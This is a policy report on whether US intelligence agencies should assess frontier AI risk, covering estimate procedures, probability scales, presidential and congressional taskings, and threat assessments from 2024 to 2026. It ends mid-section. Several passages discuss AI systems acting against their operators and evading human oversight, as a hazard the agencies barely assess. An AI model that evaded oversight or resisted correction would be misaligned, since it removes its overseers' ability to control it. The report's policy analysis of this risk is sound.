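# Whether intelligence agencies should produce assessments of frontier AI risk

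## What is an intelligence assessment, and what is frontier AI risk?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement by government analysts about what is happening, or is likely to happen, in a matter that bears on national security. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and private companies build most of them. Since 2024, US presidents, members of Congress and agency heads have asked the country's intelligence agencies to pay more attention to advanced AI, focusing mostly on foreign rivals and cyber attacks. Some of the feared dangers of AI fit that focus well, but others involve no foreign rival, and people disagree about whether agencies built to assess foreign states can assess those too.

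### The agencies and their priorities

The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, known in law as the intelligence community. Two of them, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), are outside any government department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The CIA collects and analyses foreign intelligence and has historically led covert action, while ODNI coordinates the rest of the community. The remaining sixteen are part of six departments. Nine are in the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces. The others are in the departments of State, Energy, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security.

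Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so that someone other than the head of the CIA would manage the intelligence agencies as a whole. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024), the Director advises the President and has legal power to direct what the agencies collect and analyse. The National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior specialists under the Director, writes joint judgements for all the agencies.

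The office has shrunk. *Estimating the estimators* (Griffin, August 2026), an issue of a newsletter on intelligence history, reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director until May 2026, claimed to have cut about 500 people, or 30 per cent of the staff. It also cites press accounts that several senior members of the council left in June. Meanwhile, the council has gained duties. ODNI planned in 2025 to move work on foreign influence, weapons proliferation, biosecurity and cyber threats into the council and the directorate above it. If the council also took on AI, it would have fewer people to do the work and more existing duties.

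In US intelligence, a question becomes a tasking, an instruction to collect or analyse, mainly through a ranking of topics. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls this ranking perhaps the most important administrative tool in US intelligence. Under the January 2021 revision of ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the directive that governs the ranking, the President and the national security adviser set the top tier, and cabinet secretaries and agency heads submit their needs. For each topic, a senior government expert resolves competing claims and recommends priorities to the Director of National Intelligence, who approves them. Every collection requirement and programme of analysis then carries a code that ties it to a priority, and the priorities inform where money and people go. The Director can also add a topic at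 short notice when a new problem appears.

Presidents can bypass this routine with a direct instruction, as they did on AI with the memorandum NSM-25 in 2024 and its replacement, NSPM-11, in 2026. Congress can also require coverage of a subject by law. Otherwise, a low-ranked subject will probably get few collectors and analysts, even if people elsewhere in government worry about it.

### How agencies write an estimate

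The agencies' most formal joint product is a national intelligence estimate, a shared judgement on one question, usually looking years ahead. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme is a good case to follow because *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how it came about. Gregory Treverton was then at the RAND Corporation and later chaired the National Intelligence Council.

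An estimate starts with a request from a senior official, from Congress or from the council itself. The council wanted to update its old judgement on Iran, and Congress then required an estimate in a defence act. A national intelligence officer, the council's specialist for a region or subject, writes terms of reference that set the questions, the drafters and the schedule, and the agencies comment on them. One or more analysts, often on loan from the CIA, write a draft. After the council has criticised the draft, agency representatives meet to go through it line by line, a stage insiders call coordination. For the Iran estimate, this took several rounds of several days each. The agencies that supplied the raw information must also submit a formal review of how good their sources are. That rule followed the failure of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the agencies wrote in about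 four weeks. Finally, the agency heads meet under the Director to approve the text.

The Iran draft was nearly finished in June 2007 when new information arrived. The analysts re-examined the earlier evidence in light of this information and checked whether Iran might have planted it. The agency heads approved the final assessment on 27 November. It had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, and opened with the judgement, made "with high confidence", that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003.

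Readers can see in the text itself who disagreed and about what, and this is much of the value of such an assessment. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb before 2013, while the other agencies thought it would probably be able to at some point between 2010 and 2015.

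John McLaughlin, a CIA deputy director who had been in charge of the estimates process, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation between agencies waters down judgements. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Intelligence Estimates* makes a point more relevant to AI, that estimates are most valuable when they rest on sensitive collection or on trends that outsiders know little about. The report adds that on broad subjects that scholars debate in public, the agencies may do no better than the leading scholars. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since developers and governments keep some models and plans secret while researchers publish a great deal about how AI systems behave.

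Two other documents are often mentioned alongside estimates. The annual threat assessment is a report to Congress on threats of every kind, and the latest is ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, the Director must submit it in unclassified form, with a classified annex only where sources and methods need protection, and must testify about it in open session if the committees ask. The President's Daily Brief is a classified set of short items on current events for the President and a few senior officials. An estimate lays out evidence, alternatives and dissents over many pages, while the annual report has room for little more than conclusions. A short passage on AI in the annual report is therefore weak evidence of whether much or little work lies behind it.

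### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts learned early that ordinary words for likelihood mislead. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in the 1950s, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

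To reduce ambiguity, US intelligence analysts now use a fixed scale of probability terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives two sets of terms for the same seven probability ranges and strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
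| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale is coarse at the low end, where dangers with a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-twenty chance get the same label and anything rarer has no label. This hardly matters for most forecasts, but for a catastrophe it hides a fivefold difference in expected harm. The directive partly addresses the problem by calling for particular attention to alternative hypotheses where improbable events could have large effects. Treverton reports that Stephen Hadley, national security adviser at the time of the Iran estimate, suggested going further by having estimates tie their statements of uncertainty to how much each question matters to the country.

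Probability describes how likely an event is, and confidence describes how good the grounds for the judgement are. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, explains the difference using two invented countries. Suppose an analyst writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. If the judgement rests on one untested informant, confidence is low. If it rests on satellite pictures of troops at the border and several reliable sources, confidence is higher, but the analyst may still write "probably", because Sylvania's ruler could hesitate. Probability and confidence are not fully independent, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. It would make no sense for the analyst to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and then express low confidence in that judgement.

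Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 estimate, which predates that rule, shows how combining them can confuse readers. It stated "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. The council publishes meanings for its three confidence levels. High confidence generally indicates high-quality information or a question that allows a solid answer, moderate confidence means credible but insufficiently corroborated information, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information. But the directive never defined the levels, and the university's paper found that agencies used different criteria for them. An outsider therefore learns less from a phrase like "moderate confidence" in a judgement about AI than they might expect.

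Most of this work is secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A reader needs both a security clearance and a work-related need to know, and information from the most sensitive sources has further restrictions. Agencies usually keep a report secret because it could reveal how they got the information, so even a dull fact may be highly classified if it came from a wiretap. Officials also withhold some unclassified documents. The university's paper on confidence levels, finished in 2019 and marked for official use only, became public in 2024 after a Freedom of Information Act request.

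### Four things to assess

Which systems count as "frontier" changes as developers release better ones, and because these systems are general-purpose, nobody can list in advance everything they can do. This makes them hard to assess for agencies used to counting missiles. A bigger problem is that "AI risk" can mean at least four different things, and debates about what the agencies should do often shift from one to another.

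The most familiar risk is a rival state's AI capability, such as how good China's models are, how many advanced chips its developers have and how its armed forces use AI. Misuse means that a state, a criminal group or an individual uses an AI system to do harm, perhaps to break into computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. The system may well be one that an American company sells. Theft or sabotage of domestic models means that an outsider copies a model from the company that built it, or tampers with it during training. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them.

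The first three are threats because each involves an actor with intent and capability. Loss of control is a hazard, something that can do harm without anyone intending it, as a flood or a reactor accident can. A hazard can still be grave, and a hostile state can make one worse, but a spy cannot learn that it is coming from an enemy's plans, because no enemy is planning it.

Three kinds of study are relevant to frontier AI risk, and they require different skills. A threat assessment is a judgment of what an actor wants and is able to do. Intelligence agencies routinely produce these from intercepted messages, informants, satellite images and public material. A technical evaluation tests a model directly to measure what it can do and how it behaves. It requires access to the model and people who know how to probe it, and intercepted messages are no substitute for either. A net assessment compares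 one's own side with a rival's, so it requires good information on both.

Estimates deal with foreign developments, whereas net assessments also take account of the American side. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of what can go wrong when readers treat one as the other. In late 1990 intelligence assessments held that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Largely because of these assessments, several senators on the intelligence committee voted against authorising the war, as did Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. The ground war was over in days. A former staff member said afterwards that the intelligence committee had never received information about the American side, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. Estimates have the same gap on the question of whether China is "ahead" in AI, because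 the answer depends partly on the unreleased models of American companies.

Whether the agencies should produce an assessment could therefore reasonably depend on its object. They routinely assess rival states' capabilities, so the case for assessing a rival's AI capability needs little argument, although comparing it with that of the United States would go beyond their ordinary work. They are well placed to identify who is attempting theft or sabotage and by what means, but the company knows more about the strength of its own defences. On misuse, the agencies can study the people who might want a weapon, but someone has to test the model to learn how much it would help them.

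The case for having intelligence agencies assess frontier AI risk is weakest for loss of control. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on models and records of how they behave in use, and at home private companies hold both. But a foreign developer might hide that it had lost control of a system, and secret collection could then be the only way for another government to find out.

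## What have US agencies been told to assess since 2024?

Since October 2024, President Biden, President Trump and Congress have all given the intelligence agencies public instructions on AI. Many cover how the agencies should buy and use AI. Fewer are about gathering intelligence on AI, and those mostly concern what foreign governments are stealing from American developers or building themselves.

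### NSM-25 and threats to American developers

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Most of it is about promoting, testing and adopting AI. The main intelligence taskings are in a section on protecting American AI from foreign spies. That section opens with the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own security goals. "Almost certainly" is the top term on the analysts' probability scale.

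ODNI and the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, had 90 days to review the intelligence priorities and recommend changes. The changes were meant to help the agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI developers and to related industries such as chip-making. The review did not cover the capabilities of foreign models. It may still have been the most consequential intelligence order in the memorandum, because a topic's rank among the priorities affects how many collectors and analysts it gets. The deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, so acting on any recommendations fell to the Trump administration.

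A second order gave ODNI 180 days to identify the critical nodes in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. ODNI had to work with five departments, including Commerce and Energy, and keep the work up to date. This is close to an ordinary threat assessment, but the agencies would need American companies to tell them where the supply chain is weak, since foreign intelligence could at best show which parts a rival is looking at.

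The order that came closest to requiring a judgement on whether the United States was ahead in AI went to the director of the National Economic Council, who coordinates economic policy in the White House. The director had 180 days to organise an assessment of the "relative competitive advantage" of the American AI industry. The memorandum suggested considering chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and its electricity supply, and which firms or institutions had enough money and data to develop frontier models. This was in effect a net assessment of industries, but the order gave ODNI no stated role and required policy recommendations, which intelligence analysts do not normally make.

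NSM-25 also acknowledged that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent". Biden assigned that problem mainly to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which was to lead voluntary tests of frontier models, including how far they could act on their own, and report its findings to the President at least once a year. ODNI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a smaller role, as two of the agencies told to prioritize AI safety research. An intelligence estimate could draw on that research, but no agency was required to write one.

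### The AI Action Plan

Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI soon after taking office but left NSM-25 in force until June 2026. On 23 July 2025, his administration published a general AI strategy. It consists largely of "recommended policy actions", and those on intelligence have no deadlines (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies).

One of them asks the government to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. NSM-25's priorities review instead covered foreign spying on American projects. The plan also calls for the Energy Department and CAISI to collaborate on the work, and both have people who can test a model. If a foreign developer releases a model, their staff can measure what it does while the intelligence agencies try to learn what the developer has not released.

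Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, called this instruction critical. He pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to have completely surprised many policymakers, although some open sources had discussed its importance months earlier. His example supports giving the subject a higher priority but does not by itself show that more secret collection would have helped.

Another action is for the Defense Department and ODNI to keep updating joint "AI net assessments", which compare how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. A country could be well ahead in adoption by using models it had copied or bought, so these assessments would not show who builds the best models.

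The plan's remaining intelligence work is more practical. Commerce officials are to work with the intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert advanced chips, and several agencies are to help American developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders.

The plan also links the study of American models to foreign threats. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. An intelligence agency could use that argument to justify studying domestic models without claiming any role in domestic safety. The plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating these models, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyber attack.

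### NSPM-11 and foreign AI technologies

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended the standing orders on the supply chain and on yearly safety reports. Any change ODNI had already made to the intelligence priorities may have survived, because the priorities framework has its own directive.

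The White House fact sheet accompanying NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the memorandum as a way of getting the best AI systems to soldiers and intelligence officers, and most of the memorandum does concern that. The main order about what to assess is section 4(e). It has no deadline, while most of the orders around it have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

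Section 4(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". These range from chips and data centres to training data, models and finished applications. The requirement also covers foreign uses of AI and foreign "AI governance and policies", where these pose a threat to American national security, economic security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State is to develop a strategy for working with allies against these threats and sharing the Director's findings with them.

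This clause is much broader than the Action Plan's line about frontier projects. Its breadth gives analysts freedom but little guidance on what matters most, since a Chinese chip factory, a Russian drone programme and a foreign regulation could all qualify. Read literally, it might even cover an ally's AI law that made American companies less competitive. The clause also doesn't require a threat to be intentional, so a foreign system that its developer could no longer control would plausibly count as a foreign AI technology that threatens national security. Section 4(e) therefore allows an assessment of loss of control abroad but doesn't specifically call for one.

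Section 4(c) required the Director, the NSA and the secretaries of Energy and War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to develop partnerships with "willing" American developers by 3 October 2026, to help them secure their most advanced AI. One aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The agencies may share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and improve the security of data centres. Participating companies would presumably learn more about who is targeting them, and the agencies more about the companies, but the section requires no written assessment.

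Section 5(f) gave the NSA and the Director the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI used in national security. It is in a part of the memorandum on adopting AI, so it appears to be about whether the government's own systems work as they should. The qualities NSPM-11 requires of those systems include "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. But the requirement applies only to AI that the agencies adopt, so it doesn't cover an experimental model inside a company.

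The table compares the public clauses of the two memoranda by the object of assessment.

| Object | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states' AI capability | Economic assessment of the US industry's relative advantage, 180 days (3.1(c)) | Priority collection and analysis of foreign AI, no deadline (4(e)) |
| Misuse | Tests of how far models could help attackers or weapon-makers (3.3) | Threatening foreign uses of AI, no deadline (4(e)) |
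| Theft or sabotage of domestic models | Review of intelligence priorities, 90 days; list of supply-chain weaknesses, 180 days (3.2(b)) | Partnerships to protect willing companies, 120 days (4(c)) |
| Loss of control | Voluntary tests of models' autonomy, with yearly reports on safety findings (3.3) | Test methods for AI used in national security, 120 days (5(f)) |

The change expanded work on foreign capability most, from an economic study to a standing intelligence priority. On theft and sabotage, the agencies went from identifying dangers to helping companies defend themselves. That may be more useful to the companies, but it leaves less for anyone else to read. Reporting on misuse and loss of control was cut back most. NSM-25 at least required a regular report to the President on the results of safety tests on frontier models. NSPM-11 has no equivalent requirement, although the Action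 Plan still calls on CAISI to test such models for national security risks.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress usually passes an Intelligence Authorization Act each year, which authorises spending and sets what the agencies must report on. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has four sections on AI. Section 6601, as Lawfare explains, requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The other three govern the agencies' own use of AI, and one bans DeepSeek from their systems.

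The same act orders two national intelligence estimates, which are the agencies' most formal kind of joint judgement. One is on China's advances in biotechnology and the other is on the Western Hemisphere. The act's table of contents lists none on AI. Legislators were thus willing to demand such an estimate on an emerging technology, but they chose biotechnology.

The intelligence act for fiscal 2027 was close to its final form in December 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version on 20 May by 14 votes to 3, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own on 20 July. On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the year's defence bill, which includes the intelligence act (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The committee versions show what each committee wanted, but negotiators can change or drop provisions before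 the final text.

The Senate version has eleven AI sections, which the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains. Several concern the agencies' own use of AI, for instance in choosing targets for lethal strikes. One would set up a three-year trial in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence about threats with frontier developers. Another would have the center offer outside researchers a place to study AI security, including by testing models before release.

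Section 709 would add the most to the agencies' analytical work. The Director would have to give the President and the intelligence committees an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology. Under the committee's directions, the National Intelligence Council should write the analysis, in coordination with the CIA, the NSA and others. The directions also extend the requirement to any AI agreement the United States makes with a foreign government. Each report should be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

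The committee argued that a single bad export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years, and said it knew of no formal mechanism to put a full security assessment before the President and Congress in time. Its questions cover how good the recipient's export controls are, what dealings the recipient has with countries such as China, what it will use the technology for, and what would follow if it passed the technology on. Intelligence agencies are used to answering such questions. But if the requirement applied to every licence for advanced chips, a council that has lost senior staff could spend much of its time on exports.

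Two sections of the bill assign research to IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. One study would examine how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to "inadvertent escalation", meaning a conflict that grows without anyone planning it. The other would examine what may happen when an adversary's AI systems interact with the agencies' own. These studies come closer than anything else in the bill to treating AI as a hazard, but they are research projects and cover only systems that the agencies use or encounter.

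The House Intelligence Committee worked mostly behind closed doors, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The committee lists among the bill's provisions a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, more money for using frontier models, a larger role for the AI Security Center and stronger requirements for sharing information on "AI threats and safety". The last provision could cover dangers that don't come from an adversary, but agencies can share information without reaching a joint judgement about what it means.

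Congress made its most open-ended request to the Pentagon. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a similar proposal in the U.S. Senate (2025) for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

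The committee must forecast how AI will develop over several time horizons, including which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing such systems and how they might use them. Finally, it must develop a strategy for the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI that covers the ability of humans to override the AI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

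This could become the first official American forecast to treat advanced AI, foreign rivals and human control together, but it will not be an intelligence assessment. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee, and the named members are mostly senior officers and officials who run, fund or buy military programmes. They include the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but the law gives the Director of National Intelligence no seat. The law also does not require probabilities, confidence levels or recorded dissents. Its questions about human control concern AI that the armed forces use, so they would not cover a company that lost control of its own model.

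### No public order on loss of control

No public tasking since 2024 has ordered a joint intelligence estimate of loss of control, or of the risk from American companies' models. A classified tasking could exist. NSM-25 had a classified annex, NSPM-11 called for one of its own within 90 days, and the Senate committee wrote one for its bill. The National Intelligence Council can also begin an estimate without a request from the President or Congress.

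If the council did so, section 4(e) of NSPM-11 would give it a reasonable basis for examining loss of control in China, but a much weaker one for examining an American laboratory. The Senate version of the fiscal 2027 intelligence act would narrow that basis further. Its section 609 would limit the legal meaning of "national intelligence" to intelligence involving foreign threats to the United States. In additional views printed with the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, five Republican senators defended the change as a response to "mission creep into purely domestic activities" under Biden, citing work on domestic terrorism and disinformation. They did not mention AI, but the new definition would also exclude intelligence about a dangerous model built by an American company without any foreign state's involvement.

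## What have published threat assessments said about AI?

The 2024 US annual threat assessment covered AI in a section with other new technologies. The 2025 assessment discussed it only in the chapters on foreign states, and the 2026 assessment had a separate section on it. Agencies in Britain and other allied countries have also published warnings. Nearly all of this material treats AI as something that hostile states and criminals will use. A few lines raise the possibility that AI systems will escape human control, but none gives a probability.

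### The annual threat assessments from 2024 to 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) gave AI about 200 words in its February report, under the heading "Disruptive Technology", alongside biotechnology and stealth materials. The heading was in the part on transnational issues, separate from the chapters on particular states. The Intelligence Community wrote that AI could have huge economic effects as well as unintended consequences, from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-made computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It named two countries, saying that Chinese firms already led the world in image recognition and mass surveillance, and that Russia was making deepfakes and learning to make ones that would fool experts. About a third of the passage was about how AI could speed up the search for new medicines, which is more a matter of economic competition than a threat.

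ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) had no section on AI. It sorted threats by who was behind them, so AI came up where a foreign state was building or using it. The main passage, about 115 words long, was in the chapter on China. The analysts judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces "probably" planned to use large language models, the kind of AI that writes text, to spread fake news and imitate people. The chapter on Russia described deepfakes and anti-drone equipment, and the analysts judged that AI would probably improve Russian tactics in a future war with NATO. Neither chapter repeated the earlier references to AI-made viruses and chemical weapons.

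A report organized by actor has no natural place for a danger that doesn't come from a particular actor. The 2024 report had sections on health security and climate change, but neither appeared on the contents page in 2025.

In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own section of about 370 words, in a short chapter on technology that came before the sections on military, cyber and nuclear threats. It called China the most capable competitor and wrote that China aimed to become the global leader in AI by 2030. It no longer mentioned Russia in connection with AI. The harms it described were mostly military and economic: AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars and could help design weapons, and other countries' progress was eroding American advantages.

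In a new passage in the 2026 section, the analysts also wrote that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that engineers should reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before AI came into broad use. They attached the warning about autonomy to a list of uses in war, weapons design and intelligence analysis, so it reads more naturally as a caution about how governments use AI than about experimental models inside private companies.

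The section on cyber threats covered China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs at some length without mentioning AI. The section on weapons of mass destruction warned that new biotechnology could produce novel biological threats or lead to accidental releases of pathogens, but did not discuss whether AI might help anyone make such a weapon. The agencies published less about the misuse of AI for weapons in 2026 than in 2024, even though they wrote more about AI overall.

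| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main passage | About 200 words | About 115 words | About 370 words |
| Placing | With other new technologies, among transnational issues | In the chapter on China | Own section, in a chapter on technology |
| Rivals named | China, Russia | China, and Russia in its own chapter | China |
| Harms named | Deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses, chemical weapons | Fake news, covert influence, deepfakes, better battlefield tactics | Targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, lost US advantage, machine autonomy |
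| Probability terms used about AI | "Likely", for its use in repression | "Almost certainly", "probably" | None in the AI section |

Coverage of AI disinformation also declined. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the three years and finds no meaningful mention in 2026 of AI in election interference or propaganda. At the corresponding hearing in 2024, the heads of three agencies had all raised these uses. William Burns, then the CIA director, said that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, described Russian AI tools used in influence campaigns about Ukraine.

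There is little reason to think the problem had gone away. Defense One notes that a day before the 2026 hearing, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". But the Trump administration had changed American policy by closing or weakening several programmes against misinformation. The annual report's omission of the subject doesn't prove that officials told analysts to drop it, but it is a good reason not to infer that a danger is small because the report leaves it out.

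### The Director's testimony of March 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 report to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. The prepared text (ODNI, 2026) repeats that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The version she read out, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), keeps China's ranking but leaves out the 2030 aim.

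Both versions of Gabbard's testimony include a sentence that goes further than anything in the written report. She said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of how AI is used, and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The written report calls for human control but does not describe what would happen if it failed. In the testimony, the machines themselves are the source of harm, which is close to what "loss of control" usually means. Gabbard did not say whose machines she meant, what they might do or what evidence she was relying on.

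The testimony also partly covered AI's role in cyber attacks, which the report had not discussed. Gabbard said that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats and that both attackers and defenders would use it to work faster. As an example, she cited an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers used an AI tool against government, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Defense One says China ran the operation, but neither version of the statement names a country.

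The Director's description closely matches a case that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that same month after finding a criminal using its product. If it is the same case, the only incident of AI misuse in her testimony was one a company had already detected and made public.

### Which judgements carry a probability or a confidence level?

The AI section of the 2026 report uses no term from the agencies' probability scale and states no level of confidence. Other parts of the report use the scale. For example, they say that hostile cyber groups will "almost certainly" continue their attacks and that China "probably" will keep trying to bring about unification with Taiwan without a war.

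In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to overtake the United States by 2030. In 2026 they wrote only that it "aims" to. A reader can't tell whether the agencies became more certain, perhaps because China has stated the goal openly, or stopped marking certainty in this section. The neighbouring section on quantum computing doesn't use terms from the scale either. The two sections explain terms such as generative AI and quantum bits, and read more like technology briefings than estimates.

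The agencies gave probabilities only for China's intentions. None of the three reports estimates how likely China is to succeed, though that estimate would probably be more useful for policy.

The lines about human control, "It is essential to make sure" and "it will be critical to ensure", are recommendations, so nobody can assign them a probability or later check whether they were accurate. An estimate would have to describe an event, such as a developer in a named country losing control of a system within five years, and give its probability. In the version she delivered, Gabbard introduced many sentences with "the IC [intelligence community] assesses". She used these words for China's ranking in AI and the speed of AI's progress, but not for the sentence about machines acting on their own.

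Across the three years, the Director's testimony and the reports contain only one judgement of how likely AI is to make an existing threat worse in general, and it concerns the misuse of AI for cyber attack. Theft of American models gets even less attention. The 2025 report describes Chinese theft of intellectual property from companies at large but does not single out AI developers. NSM-25 had made foreign spying on those developers a priority five months earlier, so any resulting work has either stayed classified or reached the public in other forms.

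### Homeland Security, Britain and other allies

In its 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment, the Department of Homeland Security judged that AI would probably help foreign states run influence campaigns, because it makes convincing false text, images and audio cheap to produce. Although the department's work is mostly domestic, the danger it described was a foreign government using AI against Americans.

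Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment in May 2025 of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It is closer to a proper estimate than the American passages because its claims can be checked against events. The centre judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of cyber attacks more effective and efficient, and that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. On the British probability scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent.

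Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has made the clearest public statement by a serving intelligence chief about loss of control of AI. In his annual threat speech in October 2025, he spoke of possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight. He said he was not predicting anything out of a Hollywood film, but argued that AI might do harm without ever intending it and that security agencies would be reckless to ignore this. He said MI5, GCHQ and Britain's AI Security Institute should be thinking about the problem. He presented it as something to prepare for, but reported no findings and gave no probability or timescale.

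On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The six officials who signed it wrote that frontier models would probably surpass what industry expected and transform both attack and defence. They added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The American signatories came from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks.

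This document is far more urgent than the annual report published three months earlier, whose cyber section did not mention AI. But it is a call to action for company boards, and most of its three pages are advice to patch software faster, replace systems that no longer get updates, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. The officials say these steps are not new but have become more urgent.

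The officials gave readers little help in judging their forecast, since they named no country or group, set out no evidence and did not use a formal probability scale. CyberScoop, a cyber security news site, points out that the statement does not specifically cite secret or classified sources. The site interprets the warning to mean that advanced hacking abilities, which AI companies were trying to restrict, would be widely available within the year, though the statement itself refers only to months. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI* (2026), was more specific about the cause, attributing the change to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed and scale. Testing a model can reveal such an ability without any secret intelligence collection.

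American agencies have been most specific about AI when they were accusing a foreign actor. On 8 September 2026 the NSA (2026) and two other agencies published an advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The advisory appeared outside the yearly cycle and described specific activities by identifiable organisations. Nobody has published anything comparable about AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

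### Do the agencies' few words on catastrophe mean that they see little danger?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (September 2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein recommends listening to the intelligence agencies about AI. He writes that they "echo none of the hysterics" and hold that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He argues that nearly everyone in the debate has something to sell, with technology companies gaining attention from talk of extinction and politicians using AI to justify a new cold war with China.

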